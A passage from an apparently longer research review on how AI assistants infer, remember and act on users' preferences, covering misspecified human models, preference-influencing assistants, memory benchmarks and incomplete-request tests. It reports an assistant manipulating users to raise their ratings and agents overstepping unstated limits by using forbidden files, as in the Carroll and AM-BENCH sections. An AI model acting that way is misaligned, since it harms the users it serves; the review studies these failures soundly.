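| Value of cutting the appendix | 0.82 | −1.69 |
| Value of asking first | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Value of leaving it alone | 0 | 0 |

The assistant cuts the appendix, as before. On the correct figures, cutting is the worst of the three options, and asking would have been better by 2.22. At this β, she would have to delete eight tables in a row to give the assistant as much evidence as it thinks it has after two deletions.

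A longer record only partly helps. The assistant's odds are the fourth power of the correct odds (here about 55 to 1 instead of 2.7 to 1), however many edits it has seen. If β is the only mistake, the evidence eventually favours the right goal, because a manager who wants completeness deletes only 38% of the tables. But she has about a one in seven chance of deleting the first two, and the assistant puts that chance at one in seventy, so it may well cut the appendix before her later edits point to the right goal.

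If a person's mistakes are systematic, more data makes the assistant's error worse. Suppose she wants completeness but habitually deletes 60% of the tables on her first pass, and none of the assistant's hypotheses includes this habit. After twenty tables, with twelve deleted and eight kept, the assistant puts the odds that she wants brevity at about 3,000 to 1. After fifty tables in the same proportion, the odds are about 485 million to 1. Bayesian updating settles on whichever of the assistant's hypotheses best predicts the behaviour, even if none of them is true.

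### Three studies of wrong models

Nobody has a perfect model of human behaviour, so a designer needs to know how much a small error in the model matters. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that it can matter a great deal in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, a person could differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation, and the squared error in the inferred reward could still exceed half the largest possible value.

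This worst case requires an odd sort of person. The proof changes her behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, so that she is likely to steer 10 degrees left but very unlikely to steer 10.1. Hong and colleagues therefore add a smoothness condition called *log-concavity*. Roughly, it means that if a change in her goal makes an action less attractive, a further change in the same direction will not make it attractive again. They then prove that

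average squared reward error ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the human model

The error in the human model is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the goal, so the guarantee is weakest when a person's actions reveal little about what she wants.

One study tested how a learner's assumptions about human behaviour affect what it infers a person wants. It used three small grid worlds, where the learner had to infer the value of a goal square, and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad, where it had to infer the pad's position. Most demonstrators were simulated, with faults such as short-sightedness or overestimating their control over events. One test also used pooled demonstrations from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways.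 The error in the pad's inferred position fell as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards the pooled human behaviour.

This is encouraging, but the researchers could make the model more accurate because they had already built an imitation of the human players. They also assumed that the data determine a single reward function, which Armstrong and Mindermann dispute. If that assumption holds, better human models reduce errors.

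Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked whether assistants misread what people want because people are irrational or because the assistants make wrong assumptions about that irrationality. They simulated people because they could not choose a real person's biases or check that person's true goal. They produced eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and random error, by changing one part at a time of the equation that defines the best long-run choice. They then ran exact Bayesian inference on the simulated behaviour in 20 small random decision problems, each with 64 possible reward functions.

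When the learner had the right model, every kind of irrationality except one (a distorted sense of the size of gains and losses) revealed the goal better than perfect rationality did, at least at some setting. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned far ahead merged into the next lane whichever of four reward functions she had, so the learner discovered almost nothing about which one it was. Its average error score was 1.383, compared with about 1.39 for treating all four as equally likely. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes overtook by leaving the road, but only if she cared a great deal about speed. This mistake helped the learner identify her reward function, and the error score fell to 0.690.

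When the learner wrongly treated systematic biases as random error, it sometimes ended up with less accurate beliefs than it started with. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walked to a small nearby reward because a larger one lay beyond her planning horizon. The learner assumed that she had considered both, and concluded that they were worth nearly the same to her. Using the wrong model affected inference far more than which kind of irrationality the person had. Inference was often much better when the learner assumed the right kind of irrationality, even at the wrong strength. This suggests that a designer should find out whether a manager edits only the page in front of her before trying to estimate the exact value of β. All of these people were simulated, though, and each had a single bias.

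The manager may also have been choosing from different options than the assistant assumes. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that thinks she also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that she likes flashy wrapping and high prices. Similarly, if the manager deletes a table because she doesn't know she can move it to an appendix, the assistant may conclude that she has no use for the figures.

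Freedman and colleagues sorted these errors into five classes and tested each in four simulated grid worlds, with 24 cases per class. The demonstrator picked the best route from her real options, and the robot interpreted her choice using a different list of options. The researchers measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that had the correct list. Median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong list often made no difference to what the robot did.

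The averages differed much more. In the worst class, the robot assumed the person could take the best route when she couldn't, and overlooked some routes she could take. Mean regret there was 2.059, and the maximum was 24.7. When the robot's list still included all her real options, mean regret was 0.228. The worst class does so much harm because the person's choice can be the worst item on the robot's list. For example, if she takes a long path through lava because her only alternative is worse, the robot infers that she likes long paths and lava.

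Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that a person had many options, because this makes the worst class of error less likely. This is a reasonable way to limit the damage, but the same assumption led the robot to the wrong conclusion about the peanuts. An assistant can often do better by checking which options the person saw.

### When the assistant changes what the person wants

People's preferences change, and an assistant that works with someone every day may be one of the causes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order her a burger. It is hard to say which request the assistant should follow, and harder still if it spent the months in between soothing her worries about her health because this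 kept her satisfied.

The *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process* model replaces the fixed goal of an assistance game with one that can change at each step. The next goal depends on the current state, the current goal and what the AI system does. In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a believer. He then rates each further showing at +100. Over three steps the total is +100, so a system that maximises the sum of his ratings at each step will convert him.

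We might object that Bob's later ratings shouldn't count because the system produced them. But the same numbers could describe someone who dreads exercise until he takes it up, and then we would probably welcome the influence. The mathematics alone can't tell us which case we are in. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose judgement counts:

| Whose judgement the assistant serves | Main difficulty |
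|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | It can hold her to wishes she would have outgrown |
| Hers as it would have developed without the assistant | It gives up on helping her to change for the better |
| Hers at each moment, provided the assistant does not alter how her preferences develop | It may be able to do very little |
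| The person's now, ignoring all later effects | It can still influence her through quick effects such as clickbait |
| That of one version of her, chosen by the designer | The designer has to justify the choice |
| That of every version she could become, none of which may be worse off than if it did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

Following a person's starting preferences, as in the third row, has risks that are easy to miss. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his starting preferences would urge him to become a poet and to remain one. Carroll and colleagues also argue that current training methods resemble some of the riskier rows, though they accept that these comparisons depend on simplifications. In their view, recommender systems come close to the first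 row. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles the second, because people rate a response after it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

All this assumes that the designer already knows every θ and how each one changes, so solving the identification problem would not settle whose judgement counts. In practice the two problems combine. Armstrong and Mindermann note that if people buy a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, a naive system concludes that they really like it. The same purchases could come from rational people with a new preference or manipulated people with the old one. If the manager accepts shorter and shorter drafts for a year, her assistant faces the same ambiguity.

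Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic. People help friends whose wishes change, usually in acceptable ways, without a theory of which wishes should take priority. The analogy is encouraging but incomplete, because the company that runs an assistant can profit from its relationship with the user, which is seldom true of a friendship.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that influence is natural and unavoidable, so designers should limit how a system changes people instead of trying to prevent it. They consider the last row of the table too conservative, since it would often recommend inaction. They propose maximising an estimate of the person's well-being within several limits. One limit caps the conflict that builds up between her short-term wants and her deeper commitments. Another depends on whether she would endorse the whole course of events, looking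 back from the end.

The second limit has the same weakness as the second row, because an assistant could influence the person who gives the verdict. Kanwal and Tran also want safeguards against manipulation and false beliefs, which would help if there were a way to measure manipulation and false beliefs. Their framework is a sketch, and someone still has to decide how much change is too much. Even so, it seems more practical than a rule that often forbids an assistant from acting at all.

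### Whether preferences are the right target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the more basic assumption that an AI system is aligned with a person when it satisfies her preferences as fully as possible. It argues that preferences are not ontologically, epistemologically or normatively basic. For the manager, this means her preference for short reports may rest on reasons and values, her choices may be a poor guide to those reasons, and satisfying the preference may not be the right goal for a good assistant.

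Kanwal and Tran's account of layered preferences makes the objection more concrete. The manager wants to go home at six and to produce a report that the board can follow. She also sees herself as honest with the board, and she values honesty in general. If she asks the assistant to leave a poor result out of the summary, the request helps her get home on time but violates both her view of herself and her general commitment to honesty. A record of her edits would show only the request, not its conflict with her values.

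Defenders of preference learning can answer that θ was always meant to cover more than passing likes. Carroll and colleagues let it include anything that affects a person's evaluations, such as beliefs and emotions, so it could include her values too. This answers the objection that θ is too narrow, but it makes θ harder to identify, because the assistant then has more possible explanations for the same deletion.

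An assistant could instead aim to meet the standards of its role, which is how we usually judge a human secretary or editor. A good editor asks before removing an appendix and won't help mislead the board, whatever the client prefers. But an editor still has to find out what the client is trying to say, so an assistant that followed such standards would have to infer most of the same things. Under either approach, the assistant should ask about the appendix. The approaches could differ on the poor result, which an assistant that only matched the manager's preferences might leave out.

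## Tests of memory with simulated users

If the manager's assistant has inferred that she wants reports the board can follow, it should not have to infer this again for her next report. But a conversation does not change the language model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, so the model does not retain her preference. Saving what the assistant has learned as text, and giving the model that text with her next request, is much simpler than retraining the model for each user.

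Gao, Taymanov and colleagues tested an early version of this idea in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference From User Edits* (2024). Their assistant drafted summaries and emails, and the language model GPT-4, simulating a user, edited the drafts to suit a preference hidden from the assistant. The assistant compared each draft with the edited version, wrote a short description of the preference, and stored it with the context. For each new document, it looked up the descriptions from the most similar earlier contexts and combined them to guide the next draft. Its drafts needed less editing than those produced by several other methods.

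Edits are an attractive source of information because writers make them anyway. But this simulated user edited only to satisfy its preference, while many of the manager's edits have nothing to do with her preferences.

### What happens between two sessions

Later assistants mostly follow the same five steps. First, the system records the session, as a transcript or a log of screen activity. The record covers only what passed through the system, so if the manager closes the chat and rewrites the headings by hand, it will look as though she was happy with them.

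Second, a language model reads the record and writes candidate preferences as ordinary sentences. It can invent a preference or mistake a temporary instruction for a lasting one, for example by recording "two pages at most" for Friday's board meeting as "prefers two-page reports". Researchers try to prevent both errors with further instructions. Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026), in *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, tell the model to record only preferences it is sure about. Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, tell it not to treat what appears on a screen as proof of a lasting preference.

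Third, the system merges the candidates with what it has already stored. In the version by Shao and colleagues, the model labels each new claim as identical, similar or unrelated to the closest existing ones, then rewrites the similar ones as a smaller set. This keeps the memory short, but it can lose the conditions attached to a preference. For example, "short summaries for the board" and "full figures for finance" might become "prefers short summaries", which is wrong for finance.

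Fourth, when a new request arrives, the system retrieves the entries that seem relevant, often by comparing *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. It may retrieve a note about last year's board paper because the note shares a topic with the request, but miss the note that matters because that one shares no words with the request. Fifth, the system adds the retrieved notes to the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. The model can still fail to use a note, or apply it where it doesn't belong (a fault that other researchers have tested separately).

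A mistake in an early step tends to survive because later steps work from the note rather than the session. Shao and colleagues reduce this problem by linking each claim to its supporting observations, so the model can consult the evidence when it revises the claim.

### A simulated user that insists

Mehri and colleagues built a benchmark (a standard test) to measure whether memory makes an assistant easier to work with. Earlier benchmarks mostly tested whether an assistant could recall facts from old conversations. In this one, 100 simulated users each solve 100 problems with the assistant's help, 20 from each of five sets covering mathematics, logic, general knowledge and medicine. Each problem takes one session, so testing an assistant takes 10,000 sessions.

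The language model Llama-3.3-70B plays every user. For each one, it receives a persona and three preferences that the researchers picked at random from a list. One user might want answers of at most three sentences, another might want several approaches with their trade-offs, and another might want a suggested next step at the end of every reply. Only the user can see the problem, and it describes the problem vaguely at first so that the assistant has to ask questions. The user also keeps a draft answer that the assistant cannot see.

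Before each reply, the simulated user checks its three preferences one at a time. If the assistant's answer violates any of them, the user must use that turn only to ask for a correction, so it cannot improve its draft, even if the answer was right, or end the conversation. It does not enforce preferences about answers while the assistant is still asking what the problem is. The test counts these corrections as the user's effort, and also measures how often the final draft is correct and how long the conversation lasts.

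After each session, the assistant reads the conversation and its existing notes, then rewrites the notes. It is told to look for moments when the user wanted something changed and to record what would satisfy the user next time. The complete notes go into the prompt at the start of the next session, and at every turn another call to a language model selects the parts relevant to the current exchange. After 20 sessions, the notes average 216 tokens (pieces of words), compared with about 21,700 for the conversations.

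The table gives the results with Llama-3.3-70B as the assistant, averaged over the five subject sets. Mem0 is an existing memory system that stores information after every exchange.

| Condition | Correct final answers | Corrections per session | Messages per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| User has no preferences | 62.3% | – | 12.4 |
| Preferences, no memory | 41.8% | 3.0 | 16.0 |
| Preferences, Mem0 | 43.3% | 2.2 | 15.1 |
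| Preferences, notes after each session | 46.4% | 2.0 | 14.5 |
| Assistant receives the preferences in writing | 46.3% | 1.6 | 14.2 |

The notes cut corrections by about a third. They did better than Mem0, which tended to store facts from its own earlier answers instead of how the user liked to receive them. Mehri and colleagues added the last row as an upper limit and were surprised that the notes came so close to it. They suggest that the notes contain details missing from the original wording, such as when a preference applies and how to satisfy it.

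In the last row, even an assistant given the user's exact preferences still needed correcting 1.6 times per session. Most of the corrections still needed with memory were therefore probably for failures to follow a known preference, which better note-taking would not have prevented.

The share of correct answers is harder to interpret than the number of corrections. Introducing preferences lowered the share by about 20 points, and memory recovered fewer than five of them. But part of that loss comes from the test's rule that the simulated user can't learn anything from a correct answer in the wrong format. Mehri and colleagues accept that real people can often use such an answer.

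Memory helped weaker models less. With Qwen-2.5-7B, adding notes reduced the share of correct answers from 36.2% to 35.2%. Mehri and colleagues then trained the model to write better notes, using the user's corrections as a checklist. The model wrote several versions of the notes for the same conversation, and a second model scored each version from 0 to 3 on whether it covered every preference the user had enforced without inventing any. Well-formatted output earned an additional reward. Training then made the versions that scored above the group's average more likely. This raised Qwen's share of correct answers to 39.6%.

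This training signal is easy to collect because the simulated user has to complain whenever the assistant breaks a preference. But if the assistant happens to satisfy a preference from the start, the user never mentions it, so recording it in the notes brings no reward. The signal would miss many more preferences with a real manager, who lets many small annoyances pass.

An assistant could reread every old conversation instead of keeping notes. Mehri and colleagues tried this on the medical questions. Correct answers fell to 44.1%, from 45.8% with no history and 50.0% with notes, and the assistant often produced meaningless replies. That result may be due more to the model, Llama-3.3-70B, than to the method. Shao and colleagues tested newer models on questions about past conversations. On LongMemEval, where the conversations are short enough for the models to read at once, GPT-5.5 answered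 94% correctly from the full text and 82% from their system's memory. On histories of up to a million tokens, accuracy was 68% with the memory and 51% with the full text. For a user with a short history, then, summarising can make answers less accurate. These tests measured recall, though, and the results may be different for following a preference.

Mehri and colleagues also ran a study with 19 students and software engineers, who volunteered through a university. Each person worked with an assistant that had memory and one that did not, over three sessions of coding and three of mixed work (writing, mathematics and coding). By the third coding session, the median conversation took 6 turns with memory and 10 without. In the mixed sessions, the medians were 4 and 8. The median score for following preferences, on a five-point scale, was 4 with memory and 3 without for coding, and 5 and 3 for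 mixed work.

These differences are large for such a small group and unlikely to be pure chance. The averages already differed by 1.7 turns in the first coding session, before either assistant had anything to remember, but the difference grew to 3.8 by the third. Part of the gap in satisfaction opened because people grew tired of the assistant without memory. Over the three coding sessions, average satisfaction fell from 3.79 to 2.63 without memory and rose from 3.42 to 3.89 with it.

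The study is weaker as evidence that an assistant can discover what someone wants, because the researchers told the volunteers which preferences to adopt and enforce. Volunteers could add their own, and the notes included some of these, mostly about readability. Several also found that repeating a preference during a session worked better than relying on the assistant to remember it.

### When to look at the history

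An assistant with a memory doesn't have to use it for every request. If the manager highlights an unfamiliar term in an article, she may want a definition, a comparison with related terms, or the term's origin. Her past requests could help if she nearly always wants definitions, but they could mislead the assistant if the passage makes it obvious that she wants something else this time.

In *IntPro*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to decide, for each new case, whether to infer a user's intent from the present context or first search that user's earlier records. Their system, also called IntPro, would sit between the user and a larger assistant and supply the assistant with the user's probable intent.

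IntPro has to search its records for occasions when the user had the same intent, before it knows what that intent is. A search for similar text tends to find records on the same subject instead. So IntPro writes one or more guesses at the intent, such as "she highlighted this term because she wants its definition", and searches for stored explanations that resemble them. On a set of scripted dialogues, a search found at least one record with the right intent 27% of the time when it used the full context, 53% when it used only the speaker's words, and 56% when it used a guess. Much of the improvement therefore came from leaving out the surrounding dialogue.

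The training reward has a term for the choice itself. The model attempts each training case eight times, and α (alpha) is the share of attempts that get the intent right. Correct direct answers earn more when α is high, and correct answers after a search earn more when α is low. Combined with the reward for accuracy, this favours searching whenever

accuracy with search − accuracy without search > α − ½

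If the model gets a case right in seven of eight attempts, searching has to improve accuracy by at least 37.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. If it succeeds only once in eight, the reward favours searching even when searching is somewhat less accurate. This encourages the model to search the history on cases it can't otherwise solve.

Liu and colleagues ran this test on labelled records, without simulated users. The records came from three sources: 23 people who highlighted passages in articles, accounts on the Chinese social network Weibo, and characters in scripted dialogues. The model had to choose the right label from a fixed list of 12 reading intents, seven reasons for posting, or 30 intents in dialogue. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for one model, Qwen3-4B.

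| Use of the history | Reading | Weibo posts | Scripted dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 48.7 | 75.5 | 67.3 |
| Always | 45.4 | 77.2 | 66.9 |
| In randomly chosen cases, as often as IntPro | 48.3 | 76.3 | 67.2 |
| When IntPro chooses | 51.5 | 79.6 | 69.7 |
| Best possible choice in every case | 57.5 | 85.6 | 76.5 |

IntPro consulted the history in 12% of the reading cases, 45% of the Weibo posts and 20% of the dialogue cases. The comparison with random choice is the most informative, because it shows that IntPro gained from picking suitable cases and not just from searching less often. But the gains are small. On Weibo, IntPro got 12 more of the 486 posts right when it chose whether to search than when it always searched.

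Retrieval can cause errors even when every stored record is accurate. In one dialogue, the model correctly understood "Just do nothing" as advice without any history, but classified it as opposition after retrieving several earlier denials by the same character. In another case, a reader wanted a term's definition, but the model concluded that she wanted the term's history because it retrieved a record of her highlighting a nearly identical term.

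An assistant in ordinary use would also have to work from a memory made up largely of its own guesses about the user's intent, some of them wrong. In this test, annotators had labelled every record in IntPro's library with the user's intent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test unlabelled or changing histories, or whether a better guess at the intent leads to a better answer.

### Rules about when to help

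An assistant that offers help unasked may benefit most from remembering when the user wants to be left alone. Shao and colleagues built Coco, a program that watches the screen and decides every few seconds whether to offer help. Coco starts with no knowledge of its user's habits.

Coco treats an accepted suggestion as evidence for helping at similar moments, and a dismissed one as evidence against it. With only these signals, it could drift towards saying nothing, because users can't dismiss a suggestion it never makes. The model therefore also rereads its log for times when it stayed silent and the user then repeated the same operation, got stuck or opened a chatbot, and it marks those silences as mistakes. Shao and colleagues accept that this is guesswork. For example, someone who repeats an operation forty times may be checking each result and not want help.

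A language model then examines the wrong decisions and proposes general rules about the user. Another call to the model adds, rewrites or deletes rules in a list, which becomes part of the prompt. One of the researchers used Coco for a week, and the rules became more specific. By the second day, a rule treated a visible "TODO" in a document as a sign that the user might welcome help. By the fifth, the rule applied only when the user was filling in the "TODO", not when they were scrolling through the document. By the seventh, Coco had learned to offer help with writing missing text but to leave the user to insert material they had already verified. The researchers also tested a version that adjusts a small set of extra weights instead of writing rules, which worked better on one of three models.

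For a larger test, Shao and colleagues used recordings of 108 long computer tasks and wrote four personas, ranging from one who wants to hand over repetitive work to one who prefers to learn by doing. The language model Kimi-K2.6 labeled whether each persona would want help at a given moment, and humans checked the positive labels. The main measure was *F1*, which combines precision (the share of offers that the user wanted) with recall (how often the assistant offered help when the user wanted it). F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall are high.

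With the model Qwen-3.5-9B, learned rules raised the average F1 from 0.186 to 0.483, but much of the improvement could come from offering help more often. Based on the published counts, a program that offered help at every test moment would average about 0.44, mainly because the persona most eager for help wanted it at 192 of its 237 test moments.

Shao and colleagues reply that precision and accuracy rose too. Accuracy, the better evidence of the two, went from 65% to 78%, while a program that never offered help would score about 65% and one that always offered it about 35%. So Coco did learn something about timing, but it would also interrupt users more. When the persona wanted no help, Coco intervened 25% of the time after learning, compared with 5% before. The paper calls this increase slight, but someone trying to concentrate would notice it first.

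The rules also did better than giving the model the persona's description, which scored 0.393. Together with the similar result from Mehri and colleagues, this suggests that a general statement of what someone likes is hard to apply without examples. Part of Coco's advantage may come from the test, though, because the prompt that proposes new rules includes the reason behind each correct label, and people seldom give a reason when they dismiss a suggestion. Kimi-K2.6, which wrote those reasons, also had instructions to refer to the persona's preferences in them.

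Ten people then used Coco with the rule-writing method on their own computers for a week. A thumbs-up counted as a correct offer, a thumbs-down or dismissal as a false alarm, and a direct request for help as a missed opportunity. The average F1 rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six of the ten scored zero on the first day because no suggestion was useful, but all six later received some they rated helpful.

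This is encouraging because these people had wishes of their own. But the paper reports no comparison group with a version of Coco that did not learn, so we can't separate Coco's learning from the users' own. When Coco suggested quiz questions to one participant who was learning new material, she took up the idea repeatedly, and Coco became better at offering it. This was probably good for her, but it may have raised the score partly by changing what she wanted. The measure also misses everyone who wanted help but didn't ask for it.

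### Holding an intention until the right moment

People sometimes want to do something but can't do it until later. Suppose the manager finds on Monday that a figure is wrong and that only the finance director has the correct one. She meets him on Thursday about something else. An assistant that remembered the wrong figure could remind her to ask him about it, even though she never told it to. Psychologists call remembering to do something at the right time *prospective memory*. In *ProMemAgent*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) built an assistant to do this for users. They note that OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse still rely largely on users to state the goals they want followed up.

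Thursday's meeting may have nothing in common with Monday's spreadsheet, so a search for events similar to the meeting would probably miss the spreadsheet. ProMemAgent therefore prepares for later searches when it stores an event. A language model extracts facts from the event and writes *cues*, which describe future situations or times in which each fact might become useful, such as "talking to the finance director". When a later event matches a cue, the system retrieves the original event. It also links each fact to events that change or settle it, so if she gets the figure by email on Wednesday, the assistant doesn't need to mention it on Thursday.

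The test uses synthetic personas and written timelines of 200 everyday events. On average, about 115 events separate the moment an intention forms from the moment of decision. Each of the 250 scenarios has four versions, and the assistant should speak up in only one. In the other three, the intention never forms, something settles it beforehand, or no opportunity arises. This design makes it easy to spot an assistant that merely offers plausible reminders.

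ProMemAgent reached 75.2% on F1, which here also requires the reminder to be about the right thing. The best competitor, GPT-5.4 with the whole timeline as input, reached 65.5%. GPT-5.4 caught more of the intentions (77.2% against 66.7%), but it gave a reminder in 24.0% of the cases where it should not have, compared with 4.3% for ProMemAgent.

The comparison is not quite even, because Xu and colleagues had trained ProMemAgent's decision model on other scenarios from the same benchmark and had not trained GPT-5.4 this way. Tests with parts of the system removed give a fairer idea of what the memory contributes. Without retrieval by cues, F1 fell to 32.3%. Without links to later events, the assistant recalled as many original intentions, but its false alarms rose from 4.3% to 14.7% because it kept reminding people of things they had already dealt with. On a smaller set with real video and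 sound matched to the events, ProMemAgent still led, 65.5% to 55.2%.

Nobody in the test received a reminder, so the test did not measure whether people would welcome one. The manager may remember that she needs the figure and prefer to raise it after the meeting.

### Preferences written in advance

In the simulated tests, somebody wrote down what the user wanted before the assistant began, because the researchers needed a known answer to score against. But fixing the answer in advance removes most of what makes the manager hard to understand. She had not decided what to drop first if time ran out, so there was no answer yet for an assistant to discover.

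The benchmark by Mehri and colleagues makes learning even easier, because the user states each preference as soon as the assistant violates it. The assistant mainly has to record the preferences accurately and follow them. It never has to choose between two explanations of the same edit, which is where theory predicts the most serious mistakes. All three preferences are equally mandatory, so the benchmark does not measure whether an assistant can learn priorities. The preferences also stay the same for 20 sessions, so a memory system that could never forget anything would do very well. Xu and colleagues test only changes that resolve an errand, not changes in how someone likes to work.

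The same model can also fill more than one role in a test. In the results table from Mehri and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B plays both the user and the assistant. If it tends to describe and recognise a preference in the same words, its notes may work better for a user it simulates than for a person. Mehri and colleagues had to leave coding out of the benchmark because the simulator did not behave reliably there. Finding out how closely such simulators resemble people, and what the memories of deployed assistants contain, requires other kinds of evidence.

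Coco's ten users were real people, and nobody had written down what they wanted. Shao and colleagues could therefore count how many suggestions the users accepted, but could not check whether the rules Coco had learned about them were true.

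## Tests of incomplete and changing requests with simulated users

The simulated users in most memory tests had fixed preferences, and some complained whenever an assistant went against one. The manager with the forty-page report is harder to help. She may know what she wants but leave some of it unsaid, such as that the report has to suit the board. She may change her mind, settling for a table of totals when she learns that the regional results won't all fit on one page. Or she may have no preference yet. If the assistant asks whether to adjust the figures for inflation, she can't answer until somebody explains what difference it makes.

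A clarifying question works well when the user already knows the answer. If she later changes her mind, her earlier answer goes out of date, and if she has no preference yet, she can only guess or say she doesn't know.

### Taking information out of a complete request

To test whether an assistant notices what a person left unsaid, researchers need to know what that was. They usually start with a complete task whose outcome a program can check, then remove one piece of information or make it ambiguous. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with 48 computer tasks, such as transcribing audio or setting the permissions on a folder. Each task has one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. In one task, the complete request is to count the lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal asks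 for a suitable summary, and the version with no goal names the file without saying what to do with it.

They tested five models, each in four *harnesses*. A harness is the software that assembles what a model reads and carries out the actions the model chooses. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the intended task and kept to all the original constraints, including any that the request no longer mentioned. The table gives averages over 20,160 runs.

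| Version of the request | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

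Most agents failed to finish when the request left out the goal. When it left out the constraints, they finished as often as before, but always by doing something the person would have forbidden. This result is partly due to the design, because agents cannot obey a rule they never received, and the researchers had supplied tools that led to the forbidden material. Still, leaving out a limit can cause harm that nobody notices. The manager would notice an unfinished report and explain what she meant, but she might never learn that a finished one drew on a confidential file.

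The agents could ask questions, but nobody replied. To estimate how much replies would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of every run that contained a question with the average result for the same model, harness and task under the complete request. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. Agents succeed about three times in four with a complete request, so the 3.2-point gain implies that they asked questions in only about 4% of the runs with missing constraints. The method tends to overstate the benefit of replies, because it assumes that every question recovers all the missing information and that the agent loses nothing by starting without it.

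How often an agent asked depended on the harness at least as much as on the model. In the harness NullClaw, agents asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised the average success of DeepSeek's V4 Pro by 8.6 points and lowered that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.1. A model's results in one harness may therefore be a poor guide to how it performs in a product that uses another.

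The two OpenAI models did best of the five with complete requests and worst with incomplete ones. The order of the models stayed the same after the researchers credited each one for its questions, so the OpenAI models don't seem to have ranked last just because they stopped to ask and nobody answered.

Kaiyu Huang and colleagues counted questions without marking them right or wrong. Other benchmarks penalise needless questions, because otherwise an assistant could get full marks by asking about everything. HiL-Bench, for instance, deducts marks both for asking too much and for failing to ask when the agent needs help. IN3, one of the benchmarks used in *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), mixes complete and incomplete instructions. A model is right only if it asks about the incomplete ones and goes ahead with the rest.

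### When the answer arrives

The act-or-ask rule compares asking with acting at one moment, but in a long task the assistant can also ask later. By then it may have found the answer in the files, or done so much work that the answer comes too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much value an answer loses by arriving late. They took 84 incomplete tasks from three benchmarks and sent the agent the missing information in a user message, whether or not it had noticed the gap. The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the agent usually needed when the request was complete.

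Each agent tried each task three times under each condition. The table shows how often at least one of the three attempts succeeded when the request left out either the goal or an input, such as which data to use.

| Task and missing information | Never told | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using online tools, goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
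| Using online tools, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Repairing code, goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Repairing code, input | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

In the tasks with online tools, the agent had to learn a missing goal almost at once for it to help. These tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point falls at the first or second action. Missing inputs lost their value more gradually, perhaps because an agent can find some of them by looking around. In the code repairs, learning the goal late still helped, raising success from 46% to 71% even at the 90% point.

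The detailed results don't support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that any answer arriving after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. Very late answers seemed to do harm in the tasks with online tools, but in code repair every type of answer that arrived at 70% or 90% was better than none. The samples are also small. The figures for a missing goal with online tools come from 18 pairings of a model with a task, so the fall from 78% to 39% is from 14 successes to 7.

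Gulati and colleagues explain the loss of value by how far the agent has committed itself:

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing information. If half of what the manager's assistant has done depends on who will read the report, learning this now is worth at most half what it was at the start. The formula assumes that the assistant can't undo its work, which is true of a sent email but seldom of a draft. This may be why late answers still helped in code repair, where an agent can rewrite what it has written. The formula also implies that if the first action depended on the answer, the answer is worthless right after that action, so it is better read as an intuition than as a strict limit.

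The researchers also ran 300 sessions of simulated office work in which agents could ask questions on their own. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks at the best time, but the idea of a best time comes mainly from the other two benchmarks. On these office tasks, the timing of information about the goal made no reliable difference, because agents seldom succeeded even when they had it from the start.

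### What agents ask about

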